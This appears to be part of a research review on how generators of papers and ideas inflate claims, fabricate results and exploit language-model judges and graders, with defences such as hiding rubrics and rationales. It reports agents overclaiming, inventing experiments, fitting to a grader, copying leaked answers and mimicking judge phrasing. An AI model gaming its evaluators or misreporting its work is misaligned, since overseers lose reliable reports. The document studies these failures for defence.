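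Baumann and colleagues also read five papers, chosen at random from those whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions, but some added content. One paper had gained an experiment that never took place, with accuracy figures. Another had gained a theorem without a proof, and a third had a new section answering questions that reviewers might ask. A fourth, on a method for making undetectable deepfakes, had gained a section on the method's social impact, and the researchers concede that adding it was not a bad idea.

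These checks show that style changed, but they don't rule out changes in substance. A word count can't detect an invented experiment, and the close reading of five papers found one. Such additions are unsurprising, because the rewriting model received the reviewer's score and comments, and every prompt told it to resolve all the weaknesses and add whatever the reviewer had found missing. One prompt also told it to use framing that would bias an automated reviewer.

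The experiment therefore resembles one round of the essay revision that Pan and colleagues studied, with the judge's feedback in the author's prompt. It shows that a single automatic rewrite, with no new experiments, can raise a paper's score, but not how much of the 0.45 points came from wording, invented content, or real gains in clarity. Baumann and colleagues also had no human ratings of the rewritten papers. A stricter test would include a version in which the model may change sentences but not claims, and experts would compare it with the original without knowing which is which.

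The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average embedding similarity of their abstracts and introductions rising from 0.497 to 0.529. Much of this increase may come from a shared style, which the embedding captures along with the subject matter. Still, higher scores alongside greater similarity are a bad sign for a search that is supposed to produce variety.

A second language model would have been a weak check. On the original papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, but only at 0.26 and 0.12 with the conference reviewers' scores. Human reviewers hardly agreed with one another either (0.14 on these papers), so noise in the human scores explains some of the low correlation between models and people. But the two models clearly share some standard, and a rewrite that meets it can raise both scores.

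### Papers with invented results

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model reviewers on papers from a generator that used GPT-5, ran no experiments and invented its results. The generator followed one of five strategies: exaggerating gains, choosing comparisons that favoured the new method, adding an appearance of statistical rigour, polishing the presentation, or including a proof with a hidden gap. A sixth set of papers combined all five. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper, and their average score determined whether it was accepted. The generator had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback.

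Jiang and colleagues set two thresholds by having the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. They set the higher one at 7 points so that the models would accept about the same share of real papers as the conference did, 32 per cent. Real papers that scored at or above the lower one, 6.67 points, had at least an even chance of being accepted by the conference.

| Strategy | Accepted at 7 points | Accepted at 6.67 points | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
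|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Appearance of statistical rigour | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |

At the higher threshold, the models accepted invented papers with exaggerated gains about twice as often as real submissions. Papers with selective comparisons did no better than real ones. Combining the strategies produced the most integrity concerns and a lower acceptance rate than exaggeration alone, whereas combining persuasive appeals had helped.

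The strategies changed what the papers claimed to have found, so this is not purely a test of wording. The reviewers saw only the paper and could not tell whether an experiment had taken place. Human reviewers would face the same difficulty, though Jiang and colleagues did not test any. The differences between strategies are better evidence of the effect of presentation. Every set had invented results, but acceptance at 7 points ranged from 32 to 67 per cent depending on what the generator emphasized.

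The two thresholds differ by only a third of a point, which is how much the average drops when one of the three reviewers scores a paper one point lower. Using the lower threshold instead of the higher one raised acceptance by 15 to 18 percentage points for every strategy, because many papers scored just below 7. A gain of 0.45 points, like the one from rewriting, could therefore change many verdicts, although Baumann and colleagues used different reviewers and a different prompt.

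Reviewers sometimes raised a concern about a paper's integrity and still gave it an acceptance-level score. o3, which raised most of the concerns, did this with 26 to 52 per cent of the papers it flagged, depending on the strategy. The figures for the other two models reach 100 per cent, but the published percentages suggest that each of these models flagged only one to seven papers per strategy. In a loop where only the score decides what enters the archive, a concern in the judge's rationale would have no effect on the search.

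Jiang and colleagues then added a compulsory fabrication check to the review and tested it on 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers about which at least one model raised a concern rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted at 7 points also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. These figures combine real and invented papers, so some of the extra papers accepted may have been real, but the additional warnings did not make the scores stricter.

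One possible reason is that two of the models hardly used the check. GPT-4.1 labelled no paper as a fabrication risk, and o4-mini labelled only a few real ones. After labelling a paper's evidence as sound, a model may be more likely to score the paper highly. This is a guess, but it would resemble what happened when the mathematics judge reasoned step by step and used the persuasive claims to support its verdict. The third model, o3, flagged 82 per cent of the invented papers and 45 per cent of the real ones.

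### One idea stated three ways

Inflated claims can raise the score of a poor idea, and cosmetic changes can make an old idea look new. Whether a judge notices the cosmetic changes depends on what it compares. Suppose an archive already contains this method for training a program to classify photographs: *in each pass through the training photographs, show the program twice every photograph it got wrong in the previous pass, and show it every other photograph once.* A generator then submits three proposals.

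1. **New words.** An oversampling schedule duplicates misclassified images in the following epoch.
2. **New setting.** A program that sorts hospital letters sees every letter it misfiled twice in the next round, and every other letter once.
3. **New theory.** "Regret-driven rehearsal" is a learning principle modelled on the way songbirds practise difficult phrases. Each experience has a regret of 1 if it ended in an error and 0 if it did not, and the learner rehearses it 1 + regret times.

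All three versions do the same thing. If the program gets the third and seventh of ten training items wrong, each version produces a next pass of twelve items in which those two appear twice.

| Comparison with the original | New words | New setting | New theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the descriptions in an embedding space | Probably catches it | May miss it | Probably misses it |
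| A judge that reads both descriptions and compares the mechanisms | Catches it | Probably catches it | May miss it |
| Running both programs on the same items and errors | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

A judge that reads only a candidate's nearest neighbours, as in the "interestingly new" check, could also miss the second and third proposals, even if it would have recognized them when shown the original. The search might return other medical tasks for the hospital letters and theories of memory for the songbirds, instead of the original. OMNI's success with synonyms in Crafter covers only the first kind of disguise.

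Running the programs catches all three, but only if the candidates are programs that accept the same inputs. For research proposals that nobody has implemented, the best available substitute is to reduce each one to its steps, remove the names and the setting, and compare what remains. Someone still has to decide whether the hospital version is a repeat. Moving a known method to a new field sometimes reveals a real difficulty, and a judge that rejects every such transfer would reject those cases too.

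### Novelty scores compared with human labels

Judges can tell real changes from minor ones fairly well when nobody is trying to mislead them. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, studied research agents on ten machine-learning competitions. Each agent made a series of attempts, each with a plan, a program and a score. Three trained annotators rated 300 attempts for how much they differed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, from 0 for a routine change such as a new learning rate to 4 for a new way of framing the problem. The annotators had instructions to consider the method and ignore the style and formatting of the code, and they agreed well with one another.

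GPT-5 then rated the same attempts on the same scale, reading each one alongside all the earlier attempts in its run. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human labels. Three other large models reached between 0.69 and 0.70. The best measure based on embeddings, the distance to the most similar earlier attempt, reached 0.64. The smallest of the five judges, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 0.54, below the embedding measure. *Debate as Reward* also uses this model for its repaired judge.

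Bhushan and colleagues also looked for three biases in GPT-5's ratings. Longer plans or programs did not earn higher ratings than the human labels justified, and errors did not grow as the list of earlier attempts lengthened. To test whether GPT-5 favoured its own attempts, they compared its ratings with those of a neutral judge, DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 gave higher ratings than DeepSeek to both its own attempts and Qwen's, but the difference was smaller for its own.

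A correlation of 0.73 is close to the 0.71 in the worked example of selection, where half of the winning candidate's score was error. The comparison is rough because the two correlations are of different kinds and noise in the human labels causes some of the disagreement. But it shows that a judge can agree well with people on average and still be unreliable about the few candidates a search would keep.

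The 300 attempts also came from agents that were trying to do well in the competitions, not to convince a judge that each attempt was new, and nobody planted disguised repeats among the attempts. The correlation therefore measures how well the judge distinguishes small changes from large ones when nobody is trying to mislead it. The paper suggests using such ratings to reward novelty in future agents, which would then have an incentive to convince the judge that their attempts are new.

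A second experiment gives a clearer reason for caution. Bhushan and colleagues measured how novel the agent's solutions were relative to human work. From the 877 to 3,747 public human solutions to each competition, they retrieved those most similar to the agent's solution and had GPT-5 rate its novelty against them on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5's own solutions averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for solutions by gold medallists, yet only 21 per cent of the GPT-5 runs performed well enough for a medal.

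As a control, the researchers scored the novelty of solutions written for a different competition with a different type of data, which averaged 2.39. Bhushan and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound and conclude that the agents' lower scores reflect real exploration of the task. But coherent solutions to the wrong problem were rated more novel, on average, than solutions to the right one, so a generator rewarded for novelty alone could raise its score by drifting off the subject. A separate check of relevance or performance would catch this in a competition, where every solution has a performance score, but it would be harder to catch among proposals that nobody has carried out.

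### Instructions to mark down trivial changes

Some designers tell the judge explicitly which changes do not count. A detailed example comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *NanoResearch*, which describes a system that takes a topic from a user, plans and runs experiments, and writes a paper. Its novelty judge receives an idea and a list of existing methods and gives a score from 1 to 10:

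- 1–2 for a near-duplicate that differs only in wording, numerical settings or details of training
- 3–4 for a weak modification that overlaps heavily with an existing method
- 5–6 for one clear local change, such as a new component or a recombination of known ones
- 7–8 for a substantively different mechanism
- 9–10 for a distinct core idea that goes beyond swapping parts

The judge must assess the core mechanism instead of surface complexity. It must not give too much credit for tuning, regularization (techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely), altering the training data or replacing the underlying network. It must give a score, its reasons and the closest existing method.

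Requiring the judge to name the closest method is sensible, because a person can then check that particular comparison. With this rubric, the judge would probably catch the reworded proposal in the example above, and perhaps the one with a new setting. But the judge compares an idea mainly with the methods on its list. If the songbird proposal's real predecessor is missing from that list, telling the judge to consider the mechanism won't add it.

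Wording can also matter at the boundary between 5–6 and 7–8, because a writer can describe the same addition as a component or as a mechanism. NanoResearch's output shows that design and description can be closely connected. For one topic, it produced three designs for three kinds of user. The program did differ between designs, but the paper describes the most elaborate as a "stronger dynamic mechanism that can support broader benchmark-facing claims".

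Xu and colleagues do not test what the rubric contributes. Their experiments remove parts of the research system, such as its memory or its planner, but keep the same novelty judge throughout. Three doctoral researchers rated the system's output on their own topics, and their average novelty scores went from 6 in the first round to 7 in the second and 6.7 in the third. The model's scores on other topics went from 5.0 to 5.2 and then 5.6. Because the researchers and the model did not rate the same ideas, and no judge without the warnings was tested, these scores give little evidence about whether the rubric works.

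A direct test would give the judge pairs of an existing method and a trivial variant of it, with and without the warnings. It would also need some real innovations, because a judge that marked down everything would mark down the trivial variants too. Finally, it would need an agreed list of trivial changes, and designers disagree about which changes are trivial. The code-comparison prompt from Lange and colleagues counts a change of numerical settings as new if it could affect performance, while NanoResearch's rubric treats the same change as superficial.

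The closest existing evidence comes from Bhushan and colleagues, who removed parts of GPT-5's instructions one at a time. The correlation with human labels fell from 0.73 to 0.70 without the rules for edge cases, and to 0.68 without the examples. Both drops are small, given a margin of error of about 0.05. They suggest that the model's ability to judge novelty depends only a little on detailed instructions.

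Verdicts can still change when the correlation is stable. If a change to the prompt raised every score by half a point, the correlation would stay the same, but a search with a fixed threshold would admit many more candidates. Bhushan and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Li-Chun Lu and others, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, which found that automated measures favoured stylistic over conceptual novelty and shifted with minor changes to the prompt. A result from any of these tests may therefore not hold under a different judge prompt.

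### Old ideas from outside the archive

The comparisons with an archive would not detect an idea copied from outside it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for such copying in 50 research documents written by language models. They asked 13 experts to search for existing work that each document resembled, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such ideas seemed. The experts concluded that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. These documents did not credit their sources, and automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for detecting the borrowing.

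The change in the experts' task matters as much as the percentage. An expert who reads a proposal and rates its novelty relies on memory, as a language model does when it judges without searching. Finding the closest predecessor requires a comparison that the proposal's wording doesn't control. The instruction could also have made the experts too ready to see resemblances, so the original authors' confirmation is important. But the experts may also have missed some sources, so the true share could be higher.

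The study also gives a rough idea of how often generators produce disguised repeats, which tests of judges leave out. Gupta and Pruthi did not train any system to hide its sources, yet about one document in four repeated or borrowed heavily from earlier work. The worked example of selection, by comparison, assumed that 1 per cent of candidates used a trick. If a judge mistakes even a modest share of the repeats for new ideas, a search would not need many candidates to find one that fools the judge.

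## What has been observed in research agents and deployed loops

People who run research agents and optimization loops for practical purposes have also recorded inflated claims and output shaped to suit a judge. Their reports can show that a failure happened and sometimes the steps that led to it. But they rarely include a reliable failure rate, and most lack the comparison needed to identify a cause.

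### Four attempts to write a research paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an attempt to turn machine-learning ideas into finished papers with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas, planned experiments and evaluated results. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. Three of the four ideas that reached the experimental stage failed.

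One failed plan was to combine differentiable tree search (DTS) with a model of a world where actions have uncertain outcomes. Training completed less than 1 per cent of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, but the program kept the name "Stochastic-DTS". In another attempt, Claude Code mistakenly gave the baseline system rewards of zero, and the baseline ended up 95 per cent below published results.

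The agents repeatedly reported success despite such failures. When Claude Code wrote up results, it would describe the work as the "first ever paper" in an area or claim "seminal contributions", whatever the experiments had shown. Trehan and Chopra did not count how often this happened.

The fourth idea was to detect attempts to bypass a model's safety rules by measuring how inconsistent the model's answers were. The detector failed, and an agent changed the project's aim to explaining why. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Here too, the automatic draft had played down the work's limitations, but people corrected it before submission, so the reviewers' scores don't show how they would have judged the inflated version.

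### A habit of pleasing people, or pressure from a judge

Trehan and Chopra believe the overclaiming comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Such a model may learn to present results optimistically. They did not test this explanation, and another possible explanation is that the agents were adapting to language models that judged their work.

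Claude Opus 4.1, with four different reviewer prompts, helped shortlist the pipeline's ideas. Later, an evaluation agent, also a language model, assessed the experiments and decided whether the results were ready for a paper. But these judges had few ways to encourage inflated claims. Shortlisting ended before there were any results to exaggerate, and the pipeline did not produce several versions of a project and keep the best. People stopped most failed experiments, so the agent that revised rejected work rarely ran.

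The evaluation agent was also sometimes the most sceptical part of the system. It called "Stochastic-DTS" a misnomer and rated the experiment with the broken baseline as a poor implementation of its hypothesis. It was less reliable when it read Claude Code's summaries instead of the raw logs, and in the fourth project a person had to point out the faulty output. A confident summary could therefore mislead the evaluation agent, but the report gives no evidence that the agents became more confident as a result.

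Judge pressure is therefore the weaker explanation for these four cases, but the other explanation may be wrong too. Models may also have learned to overclaim by imitating published papers, which report successes much more often than failed attempts. Trehan and Chopra note that training data contains few records of failure. One could test this by giving a model the same failed results before and after its training on human feedback and comparing what it writes.

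The two original explanations also overlap, because training on human feedback usually optimizes a model against a second model trained to predict what people like. They differ in practice because removing the reviewer from a research loop would end the pressure from that reviewer but not a habit the model learned in earlier training.

The judges had more opportunity to influence which ideas went forward. One shortlisted idea was to train a model of the world on another model's representations of images rather than on their pixels. Trehan and Chopra consulted researchers whose papers had inspired the idea. One replied that it was among the first things they had tried, and that such methods can lose detail needed for control. A judge could easily mistake such an idea for a new one, because researchers often leave failed attempts unpublished.

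### Eight hundred runs without feedback from a language-model judge

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, with 100 tasks built from published research in seven fields. In each task, the agent learns what earlier work had found and what remained unexplained, but doesn't see the paper's conclusions. Eight combinations of a model and an agent program attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. An auditing agent based on Claude Opus 5 then examined the reports, code, logs and data for 45 kinds of failure.

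The audits found exaggerated claims or concealed negative results in 78.1 per cent of runs. In 82.5 per cent, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered its conclusion unchanged. For example, one agent compared a simple method for forecasting energy use with a neural network that had barely learned anything. The agent called the result "uninterpretable" in its own review, but still opened its abstract with the claim that the simple method was 22.4 per cent better.

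Fei and colleagues recorded only one case of an agent exploiting a reviewer's scores, and they consider it borderline. The agent treated a high score on a test it had built itself as evidence that its method would work in real classrooms. The researchers found no deliberate exploitation of a language-model judge, and they note that the agents never saw the judge's rubric.

That absence is weak evidence about what would happen in a search. Each agent attempted a task once, nobody selected among competing reports, and no agent received a language-model judge's verdict to use in another attempt. Without selection, feedback or training on the verdicts, a generator can adapt to a judge only by guessing what it will rate highly. Fei and colleagues were also looking for deliberate exploitation, but a generator can exploit a judge without intending to.

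The agents had more information on the 30 tasks with a numerical target. One agent called the scoring service 128 times and set its program's thresholds to whatever scored best on the hidden test data. The audits found this kind of fitting to the grader, or related misuse of test data, in 81 runs (10.1 per cent of the total). If all 81 came from the 240 attempts at tasks with a target, the rate there was about one in three. These cases show agents optimizing against a score when they could query it. The grader was an ordinary program, though, so they don't show that an agent would find the flaws in a language model's judgment of what is interesting.

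### How far to trust the rate of overclaiming

The 78.1 per cent figure is probably too high, because the auditing agent had a quota. A typical audit had to list at least 28 problems, including three in the report's writing and three in the agent's review of its own work, and an automatic checker returned any audit that fell short. Runs with little material had lower quotas. An auditor that must find three problems with the writing is likely to label some borderline statements as exaggerations.

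Human experts checked 50 runs, and the auditor agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But that figure covers all 45 kinds of failure together, so it doesn't show how accurate the auditor was about overclaiming. The quota is unlikely to explain why exploitation of review scores was so rare, since an auditor that needed more problems from the review stage to meet it would have been more likely to report such exploitation.

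Even if the true rate is well below 78 per cent, overclaiming would be common enough for a search to amplify it. In one run, the agent reported checking its conclusions against a catalogue of 30 passages in one historical text and 14 in another. The auditor found no such catalogue in the agent's code. A language model grading the run gave it full marks. A search that selected on this grade would have kept the report and could have used it as an example for the next one.

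The audits therefore give a rough idea of how often generators overclaim, but only individual examples of a judge accepting an overclaimed result. Estimating exposure would also require knowing how often judges accept such results.

### The missing comparison

Overclaiming appeared often even without a judge's feedback, though a judge could still make it worse. Neither study can show by how much, because neither ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without judge pressure. This is the main limitation of such reports. The two studies also can't serve as controls for each other, since they used different models, tasks and instructions, and only Fei and colleagues counted the failures.

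A matched experiment could start with a fixed set of logs from failed or inconclusive projects and have the same model write a paper from each under three conditions:

1. The model writes the paper without any reviewer.
2. The model's instructions mention a reviewer, but nobody returns the reviewer's verdict or selects on it.
3. The reviewer's scores and comments go back to the model, or determine which of several drafts survives.

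People who did not know which condition each draft came from would then compare its claims with the logs. If the third condition produced more overclaiming than the second, the cause would be feedback or selection. Comparing the first two would show whether just mentioning a reviewer changes how the model writes. The test in which papers were rewritten to raise their scores had no such comparison.

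### Production loops that rewrote their own instructions

The judge's influence is easier to trace in a system that uses its verdicts to decide what to keep. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such systems, mostly to review contracts and other commercial documents. One model proposed changes to another model's instructions, and the system kept a change only if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall. Many of the tests relied at least partly on a language model to decide whether a case passed.

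Wahi groups the failures into four classes. The paper counts eleven kinds of failure, although it lists twelve.

| Class | Kinds listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the judge | 4 | A judge gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness although it leaked memory under load; a human expert gave it 1 |
| Faults in the scoring software | 3 | The software replaced unreadable replies with a score of 3, which made a broken judge prompt look more accurate |
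| Wrong reference answers | 2 | An import error marked a faulty contract as compliant, and the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules to agree with it |
| Reward hacking | 3 | The optimizer copied the judge's phrasing, and agents read stored answers |

Only some of these cases are failures of a language model's judgment. When the optimizer deleted the tax rules, the judge was correctly applying a wrong reference answer. The broken prompt won because of a few lines of error-handling code. In both cases, though, the loop selected a change that raised its score and made the system worse.

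In the phrasing case, the optimizer had instructed the system to begin each rationale with a fixed passage full of terms the judge favoured. The judge approved far more rationales, but the system did not find defects any more precisely. This looks like a clear case of exploitation, and the link to the judge is strong because the loop used the judge's verdicts to decide which changes to keep.

But in another of Wahi's examples, a judge of the same kind had rejected a correct explanation because it lacked a stock phrase, so some of the rise in approval may come from good explanations that the judge had previously rejected. Precision in finding defects doesn't measure the quality of an explanation, so it can't show how much of the new approval was undeserved.

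The approval rates, 23.1 per cent before the change and 80.0 per cent after it, may also be based on very few cases. Wahi used tests of this kind mainly on compliance suites of at most 19 cases each. If the result came from one of these suites, 23.1 per cent must be 3 of 13 cases and 80.0 per cent must come from 5, 10 or 15 cases, so the two rates would cover different numbers of cases.

The leaked answers are easier to interpret. In early runs, agents found and copied the expected answers, which were in their folders among the results of previous evaluations. They scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases, but 68.1 per cent after Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools. Losing the tools may explain some of the drop. The judge was right that the answers matched the reference, so this case shows a failure to keep answers away from agents and provides little evidence about a judge's standards.

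A faulty test case exposed the copying by accident. It required the agent to flag a full stop in a contract's introduction as a fatal violation. No agent that analysed the contract honestly would do this, but the agents that had read the answers passed. Wahi now plants cases that are impossible to pass honestly, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

### What the production checks caught

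The other safeguards separate the models that propose changes from the program that applies them, keep some test cases hidden, and reject certain changes by fixed rules that no model can overrule. Over roughly fifty rounds on ten sets of cases, Wahi records 13 interventions:

- Six reversed a change after the pass rate fell.
- Three blocked instructions to read files or run commands.
- Two blocked changes with too many examples.
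- One concerned the broken judge prompt.
- One concerned an impossible case that an agent had passed.

Wahi warns against using these figures to infer how common each kind of failure is. The count also overstates what the automatic checks achieved. According to the paper, only a human audit caught the broken prompt. The two rejections for excess examples arose because the optimizer's instructions allowed more examples than the check did.

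The six reversals are more informative because they show that running the system was a better test than reading a proposal written to win approval. In each, a language model had read and approved the change before a new evaluation showed that it made the results worse. One change reduced the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

The same evaluation would not have stopped the phrasing trick, because the trick raised the pass rate. Hidden test cases would probably have missed it too if the same judge graded them. New cases can show that a system has memorized the old ones, but the judge would still overrate the same things.

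### A reviewer tested on human papers

The AI Scientist is a system that produces whole machine-learning papers, and its developers measured the accuracy of its automated reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reviewer works. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five independent reviews of a paper, following a leading conference's guidelines. A model acting as a senior reviewer then combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

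They compared these decisions with the real outcomes of papers submitted to ICLR. The human figures come from an experiment at a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers a reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers it rejects.

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 |
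|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Papers that should fail but were accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Papers that should pass but were rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The 69 per cent figure may be inflated by papers that o4-mini saw in training. On papers from 2025, after o4-mini's training ended, the automated reviewer's balanced accuracy matches the human figure, but its errors differ. Human reviewers rejected about half of the papers that should have been accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of those that should have been rejected.

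This difference matters in a search that produces mostly weak papers. Suppose 10 papers in 100 deserve acceptance. With its 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of those 10, along with about 47 of the 90 weaker papers. The human committees would accept about 5 of the 10 and about 15 of the 90.

That calculation assumes the reviewer makes errors at the same rate on generated papers as on human ones, but the test does not show this. Human papers that describe their experiments confidently have often done thorough experiments, so a reviewer can judge them fairly well by how confident they sound. A generator can write the same confident description without the experiments. If a search then keeps the papers the reviewer scores highest, the weak papers that survive will be the ones it is most likely to misjudge as good. Even if the reviewer accepted all of these weak generated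 papers, its accuracy on human papers would still be 66 per cent.

In the AI Scientist, o4-mini scores papers only after they are finished, so the search doesn't directly optimize the review scores. GPT-4o chooses which experiments to develop, partly by the quality of their plots, and a language model picks the most promising experiment at the end of each stage. GPT-4o and o4-mini both come from OpenAI and may share errors, so selection by GPT-4o could favour papers that o4-mini overrates.

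This makes two of the system's main results harder to interpret. Yamada and colleagues found that the reviewer's scores rose with newer underlying models and with more experiments per paper. The research may well have improved, since newer models write better code and a longer search is more likely to find a working experiment. But newer models may also write more persuasively, and a longer search gives GPT-4o more results to choose from.

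The evidence from human reviewers is too limited to decide between these readings. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers to a workshop that accepted 70 per cent of submissions. The reviewers knew only that some papers came from an AI system. Only one of the three scored above the acceptance threshold. People had selected promising outputs at each stage, so the workshop's scores don't show whether human ratings would have risen along with the automated reviewer's.

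## Defences that limit what the generator and the judge see

A designer who suspects that a generator is tailoring its output to its judge can restrict what passes between them. One option is to withhold the judge's rubric, scores or rationales from the generator, so that it has less information about what the judge scores highly. Another is to withhold the generator's description of its own work from the judge, which then sees only the artefact, such as a story, a program or the record of an experiment.

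### What a rationale gives away

Suppose a judge accepts a research proposal and writes: "The scheduling rule is original, and the link to biology makes it more exciting, but the proposal does not explain how anyone would test it." The generator could use this comment to improve the proposal by designing a test. It could also put more biology into its next ten proposals, which would only imitate what the judge praised. A score of 7 out of 10 without comments would not directly help it do either.

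Hiding the judge's rationale from the generator removes good advice along with hints about how to exploit the judge. It also doesn't prevent exploitation through selection or training, which need only the judge's verdicts. It should help most where feedback in the prompt is the only source of optimization pressure, as in the essay revisions of Pan, He and colleagues.

### Scores with and without reasons

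Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, tested what a search loses if it keeps a judge's scores but not its explanations. Their system improves the program that controls a shopping agent, a language model that looks for products in a simulated online shop. One model rewrites the program, the new version attempts 500 shopping tasks, and a judge reads the records. The judge's average score decides whether the new version replaces the old one. The judge also writes diagnostics, which describe what went wrong and suggest repairs. The shop calculates an exact reward for every attempt, which is hidden from the search and so serves as an independent measure.

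Teng and colleagues ran five searches of 40 rounds under each condition:

| What the proposing model received from the judge | True reward on the search's own tasks | True reward on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and diagnostics | 0.698 | 0.687 |
| Scores only | 0.658 | 0.661 |

Teng and colleagues call the gain from diagnostics uncertain. Results varied so much between searches that the 0.04 difference on the search's own tasks is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.034. Nominally the same condition as the first row averaged 0.780 in their main experiment, so repeating the experiment changed the result more than removing the diagnostics did.

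The loss, if real, is modest. The starting program earned about 0.31 in the main experiment, so roughly nine tenths of the improvement remained with scores alone. (Without written comments, MADE, which evolved charts and other work, kept about three fifths of its gain on charts.) The proposing model may have lost little because it could read the records of its programs' attempts and find the faults itself. A generator of research ideas has no such record unless somebody runs the experiments.

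Visible diagnostics did not lead to exploitation on average in the main experiment. The selected programs scored 0.749 with the judge and 0.780 in true reward, so the judge slightly underrated them. The judge could still be badly wrong in single cases. In a separate comparison, it gave 15 attempts that had earned nothing an average score of about 0.40. However, a shopping task has definite requirements, such as a colour and a maximum price, so it leaves less room for persuasive presentation than judging whether an idea is interesting.

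*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, also compared a bare score with written feedback. Language models answered requests that included requirements a program could check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A judge that could see the request gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 or a written report, and the model then revised the answer. Over 300 answers, the share of requirements met rose by 3.6 percentage points after a score and by 5.9 points after a written report.

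The score rose by 5.9 points when the model received only an instruction to revise, and adding a written report did not increase the gain. This may be because the reports wrongly listed as failed about half of the requirements that the answers already met. When the checking program supplied an exact list of the failed requirements, the gain was 7.4 points. A rationale can therefore be of little use to the generator even if nobody exploits it, and hiding an inaccurate one would do little harm.

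### Hiding the rubric

A judge can use a rubric to advise the generator without showing it the rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The judge read an answer alongside its rubric and chose one to three kinds of improvement from a fixed list of eight. A separate call to the same model, without the rubric, turned those choices into written advice, which the generator used to revise its answer once.

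There are only 92 ways to choose one, two or three items from eight, so very little of the rubric could reach the generator. The revised answers still scored higher than the unrevised ones in all eight combinations of models and subjects, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points. A different model did the final marking. These gains show that advice can still help under this restriction. They don't show whether the restriction prevented any exploitation, because the main comparison did not include revisions by a generator that had seen the rubric.

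A designer can vary the rubric during training instead of hiding all of it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so that the generator never trains twice on the same rubric. To detect exploitation, it counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family does not. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such defences leave the rubric's defects in place, and proposes repairing them before training.

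Randomly omitting criteria should work best against tricks that match the wording of one criterion without meeting its intent. It should work less well against a general claim that the answer meets every requirement, because that claim can help with whichever criteria remain. The research agents audited by Fei and colleagues often overclaimed even though they had no access to their judge's rubric, so hiding the rubric doesn't prevent overclaiming.

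Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that a reviewing model missed more exploits when the agents received detailed feedback that included the reviewer's reasons. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of hiding the judge's reasons from the generator in a search for interesting ideas. The closest experiments concern shopping, checkable instructions and questions with marking criteria, where a reason more often points to a definite fault. A judge's reasons for finding an idea interesting are more a matter of taste, so they probably give the generator less to correct and more to imitate. If so, hiding them would lose less useful feedback and protect better against exploitation than it does in these experiments, but this is a guess.

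### How well self-reports match results

Hiding a generator's self-description from the judge does little harm if the description carries little information. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026) measured how informative such descriptions were in searches based on Contexto, a word game. The game hides a word and answers each guess with its rank in a large vocabulary ordered by similarity of meaning to the hidden word, which has rank 1. A language model proposed three words at a time, then stated the probability that its guess would reach the top 100 and gave its reasons. The search kept the five candidates with the best ranks as parents for the next generation. Since the game ranks every valid guess exactly, the researchers could check nearly 12,000 self-reports without human graders.

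| Model proposing the words | Average stated chance of reaching the top 100 | Share that reached it | Correlation between confidence and a better rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 0.23 |
| Gemma-4, 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.45 |
| Ministral-3, 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 0.21 |

The models overstated their success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3, though they tended to be more confident about better guesses. Gemma was the best at telling its good guesses from its bad ones, but its stated probabilities were the furthest from its actual success rate.

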